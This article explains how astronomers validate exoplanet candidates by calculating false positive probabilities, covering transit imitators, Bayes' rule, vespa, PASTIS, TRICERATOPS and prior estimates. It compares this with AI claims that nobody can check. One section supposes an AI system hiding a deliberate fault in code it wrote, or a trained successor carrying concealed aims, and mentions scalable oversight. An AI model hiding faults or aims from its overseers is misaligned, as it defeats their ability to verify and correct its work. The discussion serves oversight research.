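# Probabilistic Validation of AI Claims That Cannot Be Checked, and Its Model in Exoplanet Astronomy

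## Planets accepted by calculation and AI claims that nobody can check

Probabilistic validation is a way of accepting a claim without checking it directly. Investigators list the other explanations of the evidence, calculate how probable each one is, and accept the claim if their combined probability is low enough. Astronomers developed the method for exoplanets, the planets of stars other than the Sun, after a space telescope had found thousands of likely planets whose masses no instrument could measure. Catalogues now list well over a thousand objects as planets on this basis. People who rely on AI systems face a similar problem, because the systems produce claims faster than anyone can test them, and the people in charge could not test some of those claims at all.

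### Transits and their imitators

In a transit, a planet passes across the face of its star and hides part of the disc. The star dims slightly for some hours, and the dip returns once every orbit. The fraction of light lost is roughly the square of the ratio of the two radii, (R_planet / R_star)². *Exoplanet Science From Kepler* (Lissauer, Batalha and Borucki, 2023) reports that a planet the size of Jupiter blocks 1% of the light from a star like the Sun, a dip that a telescope on the ground can easily detect. A planet the size of Earth blocks only 80 parts per million.

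The dip gives astronomers a period and, if they know the star's size, a size for whatever crossed it, but it does not show what the object is. Two stars that orbit and eclipse each other, called an eclipsing binary, also dim at regular intervals. Their eclipses are usually far too deep for a planet, but a telescope often collects the light of several neighbouring stars in the same pixels, and the steady light of the others makes the dip shallower. If a binary loses half its light in eclipse and supplies one fiftieth of the light in those pixels, the total falls by 1%, as it would for a Jupiter. A binary that supplies only about one part in 6,000 of the light would produce a dip like an Earth's. The binary may lie far behind the target star by chance, or it may be a close pair in a wide orbit around the target, too near it for any telescope on the ground to separate the pair from it.

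Astronomers call a real event of this kind a false positive, and a signal produced by the instrument or by noise a false alarm. In the most successful ground-based surveys, false positives outnumbered planets by about ten to one (Torres, Fressin and colleagues, 2010, *Modeling Kepler transit light curves as false positives*).

The established way to tell a planet from a star was to measure its mass. Size does not always distinguish the two, because the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter but some eighty times as massive. A planet and its star both orbit their common centre of mass, so the star moves alternately towards and away from the observer, and the Doppler effect shifts the lines in its spectrum back and forth. These shifts give the star's radial velocity, which is its speed along the line of sight. Astronomers calculate the companion's mass from the size of the velocity swing,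 its period and the mass of the star. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 12 metres per second, and a small star in its place would move it by nearly a kilometre per second.

TrES-1b, the first planet discovered by a purpose-built transit survey, shows how much work confirming a planet can take. The survey monitored 12,000 stars in one field and found 16 transit-like signals. *An Efficient Automated Validation Procedure for Exoplanet Transit Candidates* (Morton 2012) lists the observations used to confirm that one of them was a planet: sharp images to look for neighbouring stars, spectra on seven dates to rule out a massive companion, transit measurements through seven filters at three facilities, and finally eight velocity measurements, precise to about 10 metres per second, from the Keck observatory in Hawaii.

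The star OGLE-TR-33 shows why astronomers took such care. A few years into the search, they found that it dimmed regularly by 2%. Follow-up observations showed velocity shifts in step with the dips, no neighbouring stars in the patch, and a dip of the same depth in every colour, as a dark planet should produce. But OGLE-TR-33 was a triple star. The apparent Doppler shift came from the overlapping spectral lines of two stars, whose combined profile changed shape as one of them moved. Morton treats the case as the classic warning that any signal may be a false positive. It also shows that a velocity measurement, though called "direct" and much stronger evidence than a dip, still has to be interpreted.

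### From confirmation to validation

NASA's Kepler telescope went into orbit around the Sun in March 2009 and watched more than 200,000 stars over four years. The Kepler team screened every transit-like signal. They compared alternate dips in brightness, because two unequal stars eclipsing each other produce alternating deep and shallow dips. They also looked for a sideways shift in the centre of the light during a dip, which would indicate that the signal came from a neighbouring star. A signal that passed initial checks like these became a candidate. By 2012 there were over 2,300 candidates, and astronomers had confirmed 77 planets. A confirmed planet, in the strict sense, is one supported by an independent measurement, usually of its mass.

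More telescope time would not have closed that gap. Torres and colleagues described high-quality spectra of the fainter Kepler stars as prohibitively expensive, and even around brighter stars the pull of an Earth-mass planet could be too weak for any spectrograph to detect. The Earth moves the Sun by only about 9 centimetres per second. *Validation of small Kepler transiting planet candidates* (2017) also notes that fast rotation or an active surface can make a star's velocity very hard to measure precisely. The planets that people most wanted to know about, small ones in orbits where water might be liquid, were therefore among the hardest to weigh.

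Astronomers could also confirm some planets by measuring the timing of their transits. Planets orbiting the same star pull on one another, so their transits come slightly early or late, and the pattern can confirm the planets and sometimes give their masses. By 2013 this method had confirmed most of the few dozen accepted Kepler planets, according to Lissauer and colleagues, but it could be used on only a small minority of the candidates.

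The first Kepler planet accepted by calculation was Kepler-9d, in a paper printed in January 2011. The star already had two confirmed planets about the size of Saturn. A third signal, a dip of about 0.02% every 1.59 days, showed no timing variations, and its expected effect on the star's velocity was probably too small to measure. Torres and colleagues generated artificial light curves for a very large range of eclipsing systems, diluted each with the light of the target star, and rejected those that did not fit the data. Images and spectra ruled out more. Some of the remaining background binaries fitted the dips as well as a planet did, so the team compared how often such a binary would lie where it could produce the signal with how often a star has a small planet. Nobody yet knew how common small planets were. The team tried several realistic estimates and concluded "with very high confidence"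 that the object was a planet, about 1.6 times as wide as the Earth.

Accepting one planet by calculation took a lot of work, but two developments made it routine. In 2014 astronomers accepted more than 700 planets at once, largely on the argument that several false positives are unlikely to occur at the same star, so a candidate is much more reliable when its star has other candidates. Then Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest*, ran an automated calculation on 7,056 Kepler signals, which took about half an hour of computing per signal. It produced a false positive probability (FPP) for each signal, the calculated probability that the signal comes from something other than a planet. The FPP was below 1% for 1,935 signals, of which 1,284 were new. A validated planet is an object that astronomers accept as a planet because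 its FPP is below a threshold.

In May 2016, NASA announced 1,284 planets and gave a 99% probability as "the minimum required to earn the status of 'planet'" (NASA JPL, *NASA's Kepler Mission Announces Largest Collection of Planets Ever Discovered*, 2016). It also counted them as "confirmed planets". This loose usage has stuck in some catalogues and hides how different the evidence is. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive* require peer review, a mass of no more than 30 Jupiter masses, and enough follow-up and validation to make a false positive unlikely, but not always a measured mass. Planet status can also be revoked. *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* (2019) returned Kepler-452b to candidate status.

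Validation is now ordinary practice. Kepler's successor TESS and the other NASA missions have brought the total number of candidate planets to more than 7,000. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation of TESS* (Collier, Giacalone and Ciardi, 2026) alone validated 64 more planets.

### How far an AI claim can be checked

Kepler made planet candidates easier to find but not easier to measure, and AI is having a similar effect on research in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed scientists about their use of AI and found that it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of the 637 respondents, 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments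 and data collection, as Hall (2026) reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output.

These are scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog may have causes besides AI. The respondents were US and UK researchers, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, and came from online panels that may have included too many heavy users of AI. The direction of the finding is still believable, because some checks take far more resources than others.

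Some claims are easy to check. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, and a computer can then verify every step. People can then know that the theorem follows without trusting the system or understanding the argument. Mathematicians' understanding may lag far behind, and one researcher quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expects "proof indigestion" among them. But once a computer has verified a proof, estimating the probability that it contains an error adds little.

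Claims that need laboratory tests are slow to check. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google DeepMind, chose three. Assays on live human liver cells found no benefit from either of Peltz's drugs, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring. The assays could settle the question regardless of whether a person or an AI had proposed the drug, but they took time, and many hypotheses wait for each one that is tested. Google DeepMind thinks the gap between proposing and testing is widening in most disciplines. The company has some stake in that diagnosis because it is investing in automated laboratories, but its view agrees with what the scientists in the survey reported. For claims like these, an error probability is a stopgap that helps researchers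 decide what to test first and what to do in the meantime.

Some AI claims cannot be checked by any available overseer. Suppose an AI system has written several million lines of code and reports that they contain no deliberately hidden fault that would act only under some rare combination of inputs. Testers might find such a fault by chance, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists, and reading the whole program carefully enough would take longer than anyone has. There is also no test that could check a model's report that the successor it helped to train has no concealed aims.

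Claims that "nobody can check" are uncheckable only with the tools and time available now. A later spectrograph may be able to measure a star that was too faint for those of 2012, and a better method for inspecting neural networks could make it possible to check a claim about a model's aims. Until then, the overseer has relevant evidence but no measurement that settles the question, as the Kepler team did with Kepler-9d.

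AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help weaker or slower overseers judge the work of more capable AI systems. For instance, an overseer might have a second model search the first one's answer for mistakes and then judge the criticisms, which can be easier than judging the answer. Such methods may make it possible to check some claims properly. For the rest, they produce a verdict that is sometimes wrong, so anyone who plans to act on it needs to know the claim's error probability, which is the probability that the claim is false given all the evidence. This is the counterpart of the false positive probability (FPP) in exoplanet astronomy.

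### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both quantities come from the same piece of arithmetic. Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the probability of an explanation, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable an explanation is before anyone considers the evidence on this particular case. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given explanation were true. The likelihood ratio divides the likelihood under one explanation by the likelihood under its rival. Take a signal from a ground-based survey, where there is one planet for every ten false positives, and suppose that follow-up produces evidence 1,000 times as probable if the object is a planet:

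- Before: planet to false positive, 1 : 10.
- After: 1 × 1,000 to 10, which is 100 : 1, an FPP of 1/101, or just under 1%.

The false positive probability (FPP) depends heavily on the starting odds. Morton cites an earlier estimate that Kepler candidates had an FPP of around 5% or less once they had passed the screening possible with Kepler's own data. At exactly 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a planet, and further evidence with a likelihood ratio of little more than 5 lowers the FPP to 1%. The ground-based signal needed a ratio of almost 1,000 to reach the same FPP. A statement that a test "strongly favours" a planet, or a correct AI answer, is therefore not enough to calculate the probability of error without a prior.

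Most of the objects that pass a test may be binaries even if nearly every real planet passes it, because binaries may be common and many of them may pass too. The probability that a planet passes the test is therefore different from the probability that an object that passes is a planet. Likewise, when a reviewer approves nearly all true AI claims, how many false claims the reviewer approves matters just as much. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, but that ratio has to be calculated taking the first piece into account. Two tests that respond to the same feature of the data provide less evidence than two independent tests would.

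An error probability is worth acting on only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 1% of claims given a 1% chance of error should turn out to be wrong. If the FPPs of the 1,284 planets validated in 2016 were calibrated, fewer than 13 of those objects should be something other than planets. Lissauer and colleagues judged in 2023 that about 99% of the planets from that work appear to be real, which is consistent with the 1% threshold. However, most of these objects lack a measured mass, so this judgement is a weaker test than a count of known errors would be.

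To be useful, a method must separate good candidates from bad ones as well as be calibrated. A rule that gave every screened candidate an FPP of 5% would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of them were false positives, but it would never validate a planet. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, attaches a confidence to each part of a prediction, and researchers value it partly because they can see where to fall back on other methods. In July 2026, Google DeepMind described calibration for more open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

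## How a false positive probability is calculated

To calculate a false positive probability (FPP), astronomers simulate many examples of each possible explanation, compare them with the observed dip, and work out what share of the total probability belongs to the planet. The steps below follow vespa, the automated program that Morton and colleagues ran on the Kepler signals. Its developers have retired it, but its calculation is the easiest to understand.

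### The explanations and their simulated populations

Besides a planet, vespa's list contains three kinds of false positive:

- The target star is itself an eclipsing binary. The dip is shallow because the companion is very small or because the two stars only graze each other.
- The target is a triple system. Two of its stars eclipse each other, and the light of the third makes the dip shallower.
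- An unrelated eclipsing binary lies behind or in front of the target, by chance, on almost the same line of sight.

Each of these also has a double-period version. Two nearly identical stars produce two nearly identical eclipses per orbit, which a search program can mistake for a single dip that repeats at half the true period.

For each explanation, the program builds a population of simulated systems. Morton used 20,000 per explanation in the original version of the method. To make a triple-star system, the program draws three masses in realistic proportions, looks up how large and bright such stars are, puts two of them in an orbit with the candidate's period, and tilts the orbit at random. The stars for the background binaries come from a computer model of the Galaxy. The simulated planets range from two thirds to four thirds of the size that best fits the dip. Every system within a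 population is equally likely, so much of the remaining calculation consists of counting systems.

The prior for an explanation is the product of three probabilities: that such a system exists in the patch of sky where the signal could have arisen, that its orbit is tilted so that an eclipse is visible from Earth, and that the eclipse could still pass for a planet's after all the tests made so far. The first is based on surveys of planets and multiple stars. The second depends on geometry, and for a circular orbit it equals (R₁ + R₂)/a, where R₁ and R₂ are the radii of the two bodies and a is the distance between them. For example, a distant observer in a random direction would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing the Earth cross the Sun. For the third, the program calculates the fraction of its eclipsing systems that survive the tests.

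### Comparing the shape of the dip

A planet and a diluted binary can produce dips of the same depth, but the dips usually differ in shape. A planet is much smaller than its star and crosses the star's edge quickly, so its dip has steep sides and a flat floor. Two stars of similar size spend the whole eclipse moving into or out of alignment, so their dip is V-shaped.

vespa describes every dip as a trapezoid with three numbers: the depth δ, the total duration T, and the ratio T/τ, where τ is the time the light takes to fall from its normal level to the floor. For a crossing through the middle of the disc, T/τ equals (1 + k)/k, where k is the smaller radius divided by the larger. Two equal stars give 2, Jupiter and the Sun give 11, and the Earth and the Sun give about 110. Most Kepler data consist of 30-minute exposures, which blur steep sides, so the program blurs its simulated dips in the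 same way before it fits trapezoids to them.

Each population then forms a cloud of points in three dimensions, dense where the explanation often produces such dips and thin where it rarely does. If the observed dip were measured perfectly, its likelihood under an explanation would simply be the density of that cloud at one point. Because the measurement is uncertain, the program averages over the possible values:

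L_i = ∫ p_sig(θ) p_i(θ) dθ

Here L_i is the likelihood of explanation i, and θ stands for the three trapezoid numbers together. p_i(θ) is the density of each combination in the simulated population, and p_sig(θ) is its probability density as a description of the observed dip.

Two candidates at the same star can have different FPPs because their dips differ in shape. *THYME XIII* (Dattilo, 2025) analysed two Neptune-like objects orbiting a star only 75 million years old. The outer one had an FPP of 0.1%. The inner one had a much more V-shaped dip and would not have passed on its own. A planet was still the most probable explanation, but eclipsing binaries kept a significant share of the probability.

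A V shape is evidence of a false positive but not proof, because a real planet that grazes the edge of its star also produces one. Astronomers usually stack all of a candidate's transits, and if a neighbouring planet makes some of them early and others late, the stacked dip becomes longer and more V-shaped. Morton and colleagues warned that some of their high FPPs might come from unnoticed timing variations.

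### From priors and likelihoods to a probability

The validation formula of Morton and colleagues combines these quantities:

Pr(H_i) = π_i L_i / Σ_j π_j L_j

- H_i is explanation i, for example "a background eclipsing binary".
- Pr(H_i) is its probability after the evidence.
- π_i is its prior and L_i its likelihood.
- Σ_j adds up prior times likelihood for every explanation on the list, including the planet.

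Dividing by the total, called normalising, makes the probabilities add up to 1, even when the true cause is missing from the list. This is why vespa also includes two catch-all models for dips that fit nothing else. The FPP is 1 minus the probability that a planet caused the dip.

The following example uses invented numbers. The likelihoods are scaled so that the planet scenario has a likelihood of 1. This does not change the false positive probability, because a factor common to all the likelihoods cancels in the division.

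| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.44% |
| Eclipsing binary | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03% |
| Binary in a triple system | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20% |
| Background binary | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33% |

The three false positives add up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the whole column to 3.017 × 10⁻⁴, so the FPP is 0.56%. Background binaries have the smallest prior in the table, yet they contribute more than half of the FPP because their dips look most like the observed one.

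Suppose a sharp image shows no other star near the target and so rules out 80% of the background scenarios. Their product falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the FPP falls to 0.30%. Even a perfect image that ruled out all of them would leave an FPP of 0.23%, mostly from triples, so the next observation should be able to exclude triples. If the dip had been more V-shaped and the planet's likelihood had been 0.05 instead of 1, while everything else stayed as in the table, the FPP would have been about 10%.

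Because the populations are random samples, each run gives a slightly different FPP. Morton and colleagues resampled theirs ten times for each signal and found a typical uncertainty of about 12% of the FPP for values between 0.1% and 10%, so an FPP of 0.9% could easily have come out as 0.8% or 1.0%. For the same reason, *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) reports the mean of 20 runs for each candidate. The 12% covers only sampling error and does not include any error in the assumptions about stars and planets that go into every run.

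### What each observation excludes

The program vespa uses most observations to remove simulated systems. If a telescope would have detected a simulated binary but did not, the program removes that binary, which can change both the prior and the likelihood of the explanation it belongs to.

When astronomers see no sideways shift in the centre of the light during a dip, they can exclude every source outside a small circle around the target. Morton and colleagues set the circle's radius at three times the uncertainty in the measured position, with a minimum of half an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Where they had no measurement, they used four arcseconds. The expected number of unrelated binaries is proportional to the circle's area, so shrinking the radius from four arcseconds to half an arcsecond removes 98% of them. It removes few binaries that are bound to the target,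 because these usually lie well inside even the smaller circle.

The **secondary eclipse** is the usually shallower dip that occurs when a binary's fainter star passes behind the brighter one. A small planet emits and reflects so little light that its disappearance behind the star is normally undetectable, so astronomers search the rest of the light curve for a second dip. If they find none, the program drops every simulated binary whose secondary eclipse would have been deep enough to see. This test does not rule out every binary. In a strongly elongated orbit, one of the two eclipses may not happen, and nearly identical stars fall under the double-period explanations instead.

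A single good spectrum gives the temperature and surface gravity of the star that supplies most of the light. These measurements exclude simulated systems whose main star is the wrong type, including some triples whose combined colour matches the target's. The spectrum may also show the lines of a second bright star. Repeated spectra can exclude a massive companion orbiting the target.

Adaptive optics, which corrects for atmospheric blurring, and speckle imaging, which combines many very short exposures, both produce high-resolution images that can reveal stars a fraction of an arcsecond from the target. Astronomers summarise each image as a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion the image could have revealed at each distance from the target. The program deletes any simulated companion brighter than this limit. Collier and colleagues found that 72% of 68 validated TESS planets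 with such images would have failed validation without them.

Measuring a transit in several colours can help distinguish a planet from eclipsing stars. If the stars differ in colour from the target, the depth of the dip in brightness changes with wavelength, whereas the depth of a planet's dip hardly changes. *Validation of TESS Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Transit Photometry and TRICERATOPS+* (2025) added such measurements to the calculation for 14 candidates and validated six planets. Images helped consistently, but the effect of the colour data depended on the filter, the type of star, and how much the depth differed from the one TESS had measured.

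The team that discovered the planet Kepler-19b, which is 2.2 times as wide as the Earth, collected spectra on three dates, 20 velocity measurements, two kinds of images, and 16 hours of infrared observations from the Spitzer space telescope. Using these observations, they calculated an FPP of about 1 in 7,000. According to *The Kepler-19 System* (2011), the steep sides of the dip were enough to exclude every background binary made of two stars.

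Morton then repeated the calculation with far less data. He assumed that 1% of stars have a planet of about this size, and from the Kepler data and the star's colours alone he obtained an FPP of 2.8%. The most probable false positive was a triple. Morton's results for the other cases correspond, on the same assumption, to these values:

| Evidence | FPP of Kepler-19b |
|---|---|
| Kepler data and colours | 2.8% |
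| With one spectrum | 0.9% |
| With one image | 1.5% |
| With both | 0.05% |

The spectrum helped so much because it ruled out the triples that could imitate the dip, which had a hotter, more massive main star. Together, the two observations lowered the FPP far more than either did alone, because each ruled out false positives that the other had left.

More data can also make a planet look less probable. For Kepler-4b and Kepler-7b, both already confirmed by velocity measurements, adding the spectrum roughly doubled the calculated odds of a false positive. An observation that rules out some alternative explanations may fit the remaining ones better than it fits a planet.

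An eclipsing pair of stars in a wide orbit around the target can go undetected in nearly all of these tests, including images from the ground. Torres and colleagues pointed out that it may leave no trace in the spectrum and cause no measurable shift in the centre of the light. The shape of the dip is then the main evidence left.

### Four programs

BLENDER, the method that validated Kepler-9d, uses the shape of the dip most directly. For a triple, it varies the masses of the two eclipsing stars and the tilt of their orbit over a wide grid. For a background binary, it also varies the distance. At each point on the grid, it calculates a physical light curve, including effects such as the darkening of a star towards its edge, and measures how well the curve fits the data. The team rules out systems that fit much worse than a planet and deals with the rest as it did for Kepler-9d. BLENDER takes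 so much computing and so many hours of work that it was practical only for a few important candidates, not for thousands.

vespa replaced the physical fit with the trapezoid and so became fast enough for the whole Kepler catalogue. The trapezoid loses some detail. Díaz, Almenara and colleagues (2014), in *PASTIS*, accepted that its three numbers may be enough for the weak signals typical of Kepler. They objected that it wastes information when a signal is strong enough for the light curve alone to separate a planet from a binary.

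Díaz and colleagues' own program, also called PASTIS, calculates physical light curves and can also model the velocities that a spectrograph would measure for each explanation. It searches the possible combinations of masses, sizes and orbits with Markov chains, which are random walks that spend more time among combinations that fit well. Díaz and colleagues criticised the hard cut-offs in BLENDER and in Morton's method, which count a simulated system in full if it is just inside a limit and ignore it if it is just outside. For the data it models directly, PASTIS instead lowers a system's weight gradually as the fit gets worse.

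TRICERATOPS, the program now used for many TESS candidates, simplifies its physical light curves to keep the computation manageable. Giacalone, Dressing and colleagues (2020), in *Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest with TRICERATOPS*, assumed circular orbits and treated the properties of the known stars as exact. For each explanation, the program draws a million random combinations of the remaining quantities and averages how well the resulting light curves fit the data.

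| Program | How it models the dip | How follow-up enters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLENDER | Physical light curves over a grid of possible systems | Excludes systems that still fit the dip | Very high, in computing and in people's time |
| vespa | Trapezoids from simulated populations | Deletes simulated systems | About 30 minutes per signal on one processor core |
| PASTIS | Detailed physical light curves | Models velocities directly; images change the priors | Hours to tens of hours per chain, with ten or more chains per explanation |
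| TRICERATOPS | Simplified physical light curves, including those of known neighbours | Images lower the weight of unseen stars | About 5 minutes per candidate on a laptop |

Some newer methods leave out the explicit list and train a machine-learning classifier on past candidates.

The programs also differ in what they count as a false positive. Suppose the target has an unseen companion star, and a real planet crosses the companion. TRICERATOPS counts this as a false positive, because the planet does not orbit the target and is larger than the dip suggests. Morton and colleagues did not count it, and accepted that some of their validated planets might be considerably larger than listed.

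The choice of which explanations count as false positives can determine the result. Giacalone and colleagues tested TRICERATOPS on TOI-465.01, a planet about six times as wide as the Earth that other astronomers had already confirmed. The FPP was 33%. Nearly all of it, 31 percentage points, came from the possibility that the planet orbited an unseen companion, and eclipsing binaries contributed only about 1%. An adaptive optics image lowered the FPP to 19%. The high FPP therefore reflected uncertainty about which star the planet orbits, and very little about whether the planet exists. This makes an FPP hard to interpret without a list of the explanations it includes.

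### Known neighbours and the second number

Each TESS pixel covers more than 25 times as much sky as a Kepler pixel, so a target's light is often mixed with light from many other stars. Most of these neighbours are already catalogued, largely because the Gaia space telescope has measured the positions and brightness of more than a billion stars. TRICERATOPS uses a catalogue to test each known neighbour individually as a possible source of the signal.

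The program finds every star within ten pixels of the target and calculates what fraction X of the measured light comes from each. A dip of depth δ in the total light requires the star responsible to lose δ/X of its own light. If δ is 0.1% and a neighbour supplies 0.5% of the light, the neighbour would have to dim by 20%, as many eclipsing binaries do. A neighbour that supplies 0.05% would have to lose twice the light it has, so the program drops it. Besides the 15 explanations for the target, the program considers three for each remaining neighbour: a planet, an eclipsing binary, and an eclipsing binary with twice the period.

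The nearby false positive probability (NFPP) is the probability that the signal comes from a known nearby star. It is the sum of the probabilities of all these neighbour explanations, and it forms part of the FPP. Reporting it separately helps astronomers choose a follow-up observation. When the FPP is high but the NFPP is low, they can look for unseen companions close to the target. When the NFPP is high, they can observe the neighbours with a higher-resolution telescope during the next predicted dip.

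The candidate TOI-529.01 had two neighbours bright enough to be the source of the signal. TRICERATOPS calculated a nearby false positive probability (NFPP) above 99%, including a 94% probability that the signal came from one of these neighbours, as an eclipsing binary with twice the reported period. Observations with other telescopes showed that this neighbour was an eclipsing binary.

A ground-based telescope can also show that the dips come from the target star rather than a nearby one. *Three short-period Earth-sized planets around M dwarfs discovered by TESS* (2024) describes observations that detected the dips on the target stars, after which the NFPP was zero for all three candidates. Validation with TRICERATOPS now usually requires both a low FPP and a low NFPP. *From Earths to Super-Earths* (2025), for instance, uses limits of 1.5% for the FPP and 0.1% for the NFPP.

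The accuracy of the NFPP is limited by the catalogue. For TOI-643.01, follow-up observations traced the signal to a neighbouring star, but TRICERATOPS had produced no probability for that star, and the NFPP was 0.001%. The candidate would still not have been validated, because its FPP was above 99.9%.

### How much the dip itself decides

Díaz and colleagues measured how well a light curve alone can distinguish a planet from a background binary. They inserted 72 artificial planet transits and 27 artificial background binaries into real Kepler data and used PASTIS to compare the two explanations for each. They treated a likelihood ratio above 150 as very strong evidence.

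The simulated planets reached that level against a background binary only when the signal was at least 50 to 100 times as large as the noise, and mainly when the planet crossed near the middle of the star. Very few small Kepler candidates have such clear signals. Among those less than twice as wide as the Earth, 25 had a signal-to-noise ratio above 100, and five of those were above 150. The simulation also used one-minute data, which made the level easier to reach than it would be with the 30-minute data available for most Kepler stars.

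Triples were easier to exclude, even when the signal was weak, because their light curves could not reproduce the steep sides of an Earth-sized planet's transit. But a larger planet around a fainter star, in the background or bound to the target, produced a transit so similar to the small planet's that even the clearest signals tested could not exclude it.

With the priors added, almost all the artificial planets passed, including those whose signal was only ten times the noise. Given an image as sharp as the one available for the planet Kepler-22b, the prior odds of a planet against a background binary ranged from about 250 to 1 for a planet nearly eight times as wide as the Earth to more than 3,600 to 1 for one the size of the Earth. If a dip's shape fitted both explanations equally well, prior odds of 3,600 to 1 alone would give it an FPP of 0.03% against background binaries.

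The same priors made the artificial binaries harder to identify. When the secondary eclipse was too faint to detect, the combined odds no longer clearly favoured the binary, even when the light curve had. Díaz and colleagues concluded that validating most small candidates must rely heavily on the priors, and called the uncertainty in those priors perhaps the main limitation of the technique.

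## Where the prior probabilities come from

The priors that determine the outcome for most small candidates depend on three quantities listed in *Astrophysical false positives in exoplanet transit surveys* (2013): the frequency of planets, the frequency of binary stars, and the density of background stars on the sky. For background binaries, astronomers also need to know the area of sky around the target in which one could go undetected.

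### Planets, binaries and hidden sky

In *On the Low False Positive Probabilities of Kepler Planet Candidates*, Morton and Johnson (2011) made the first estimate for the whole Kepler catalogue. They assumed, based on a velocity survey of other stars, that 20% of stars have a planet in a close orbit. A planet with a ten-day orbit has about a 5% chance of crossing its star as seen from Earth, so the prior for a transiting planet was 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

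That 20% covers planets from half to 20 times Earth's width, and small planets are much more common than large ones. Morton therefore replaced it in 2012 with a "specific occurrence rate", the fraction of stars that have a planet within about 30% of the candidate's size. If 40% of stars have a planet and the number of planets falls with the square of their radius, about 14% of stars have a planet of Earth's size and only 1.4% have one ten times as wide.

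Binary stars are common too, but most pairs are too far apart to imitate a Kepler candidate. Morton used a survey that had found 35–40% of stars in binaries. Only about 12% of those binaries had orbits shorter than 300 days, his limit for imitating a candidate, so about 5% of stars have a close enough companion. *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* (2020) combined such frequencies with the chance that the orbit is tilted so that we see a transit or eclipse. It gave a Kepler target a 3.1% probability of having a detectable transiting planet and a 0.48% probability of having an eclipsing close companion star.

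To get the prior for triple systems, Morton and Johnson multiplied the fraction of stars in such systems, 8%, by the fraction of those systems that would eclipse and look like a planet, 0.15%. The result is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The prior for a background binary starts from the sky. Around a typical Kepler star, the Galaxy model gives 0.0085 stars per square arcsecond that are bright enough to imitate an Earth-sized dip and faint enough to go unnoticed. About 40% of such stars are binaries, 1.25% of the binaries eclipse, and 20% of the eclipses could pass for a planet's, so roughly one background star in a thousand is a threat. The rest depends on the area of the circle that could hide it. The following values use Morton and Johnson's figures and no information about the shape of the dip:

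| Radius of the circle | Background stars expected | Prior for a background binary | FPP from priors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 arcseconds | 0.43 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2% |
| 2 arcseconds | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2% |
| 0.5 arcseconds | 0.007 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% |

Shrinking the circle from 4 arcseconds to 0.5 reduces the background prior by a factor of (4/0.5)² = 64. But the FPP falls only by a factor of four, because the prior for triples does not change.

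The same arithmetic explains why earlier surveys had so many false positives. For a ground-based survey with small telescopes, Morton and Johnson used a circle of 14 arcseconds, which contains an average of 1.7 background stars that could cause a false positive. Such a survey can easily detect only large planets, and about 1% of stars have one in a close orbit. The calculated FPP is 77%, close to what observers had found. For the CoRoT space telescope, the calculation gave 27%, but follow-up had by then identified 25 diluted binaries and only 6 planets. Morton and Johnson argued that binaries are quicker to identify than planets and that most CoRoT candidates were still unresolved. If so, CoRoT's early results could not test the prediction.

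### One average for thousands of candidates

Morton and colleagues' 2016 catalogue shows how much the FPP varies between groups. The averages below cover the 2,857 candidates and confirmed planets for which they considered the calculation most reliable, those with clear signals that almost certainly came from the target star.

| Group | Number | Mean FPP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,857 | 15.5% |
| Only candidate at its star | 1,688 | 20.6% |
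| One of several at its star | 1,169 | 8.2% |
| More than 15 Earth radii | 256 | 83.7% |
| 10 to 15 Earth radii | 91 | 22.0% |
| 4 to 10 Earth radii | 252 | 21.8% |
| 2 to 4 Earth radii | 1,160 | 6.6% |
| Less than 2 Earth radii | 1,098 | 7.1% |

The largest candidates are so often false positives partly because the Kepler team did not reject candidates for being too big. An object more than 15 times as wide as the Earth is usually a star.

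Few objects in the catalogue have an FPP near the overall mean of 15.5%. Morton and colleagues found an FPP below 1% for about two thirds of them, so the remaining third must average nearly 50%. Anyone who applied 15.5% to every candidate would validate none of them and would still greatly underestimate how often the giants are false positives.

Splitting the catalogue helps, but one must decide how finely to split it. A lone candidate 12 times as wide as the Earth belongs to the first, second and fifth rows of the table, which give it prior probabilities of 15.5%, 20.6% and 22.0%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every individual belongs to many groups with different error rates, and the prior depends on which group one chooses. The same problem arises whenever someone uses an AI system's average error rate as the prior for a particular claim.

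Morton and Johnson estimated that almost every Kepler candidate had a false positive probability (FPP) below 10%. *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates VII* (2012) then reported velocity measurements of giant candidates in close orbits, a group that made up about 2% of the catalogue, and found that 35% were false positives. For candidates with the same periods, depths and brightness, Morton and Johnson's figures implied an average of 2.7%. One possible reason for the difference is that they assumed the number of planets falls smoothly with size, which may have led them to overestimate the number of giant planets.

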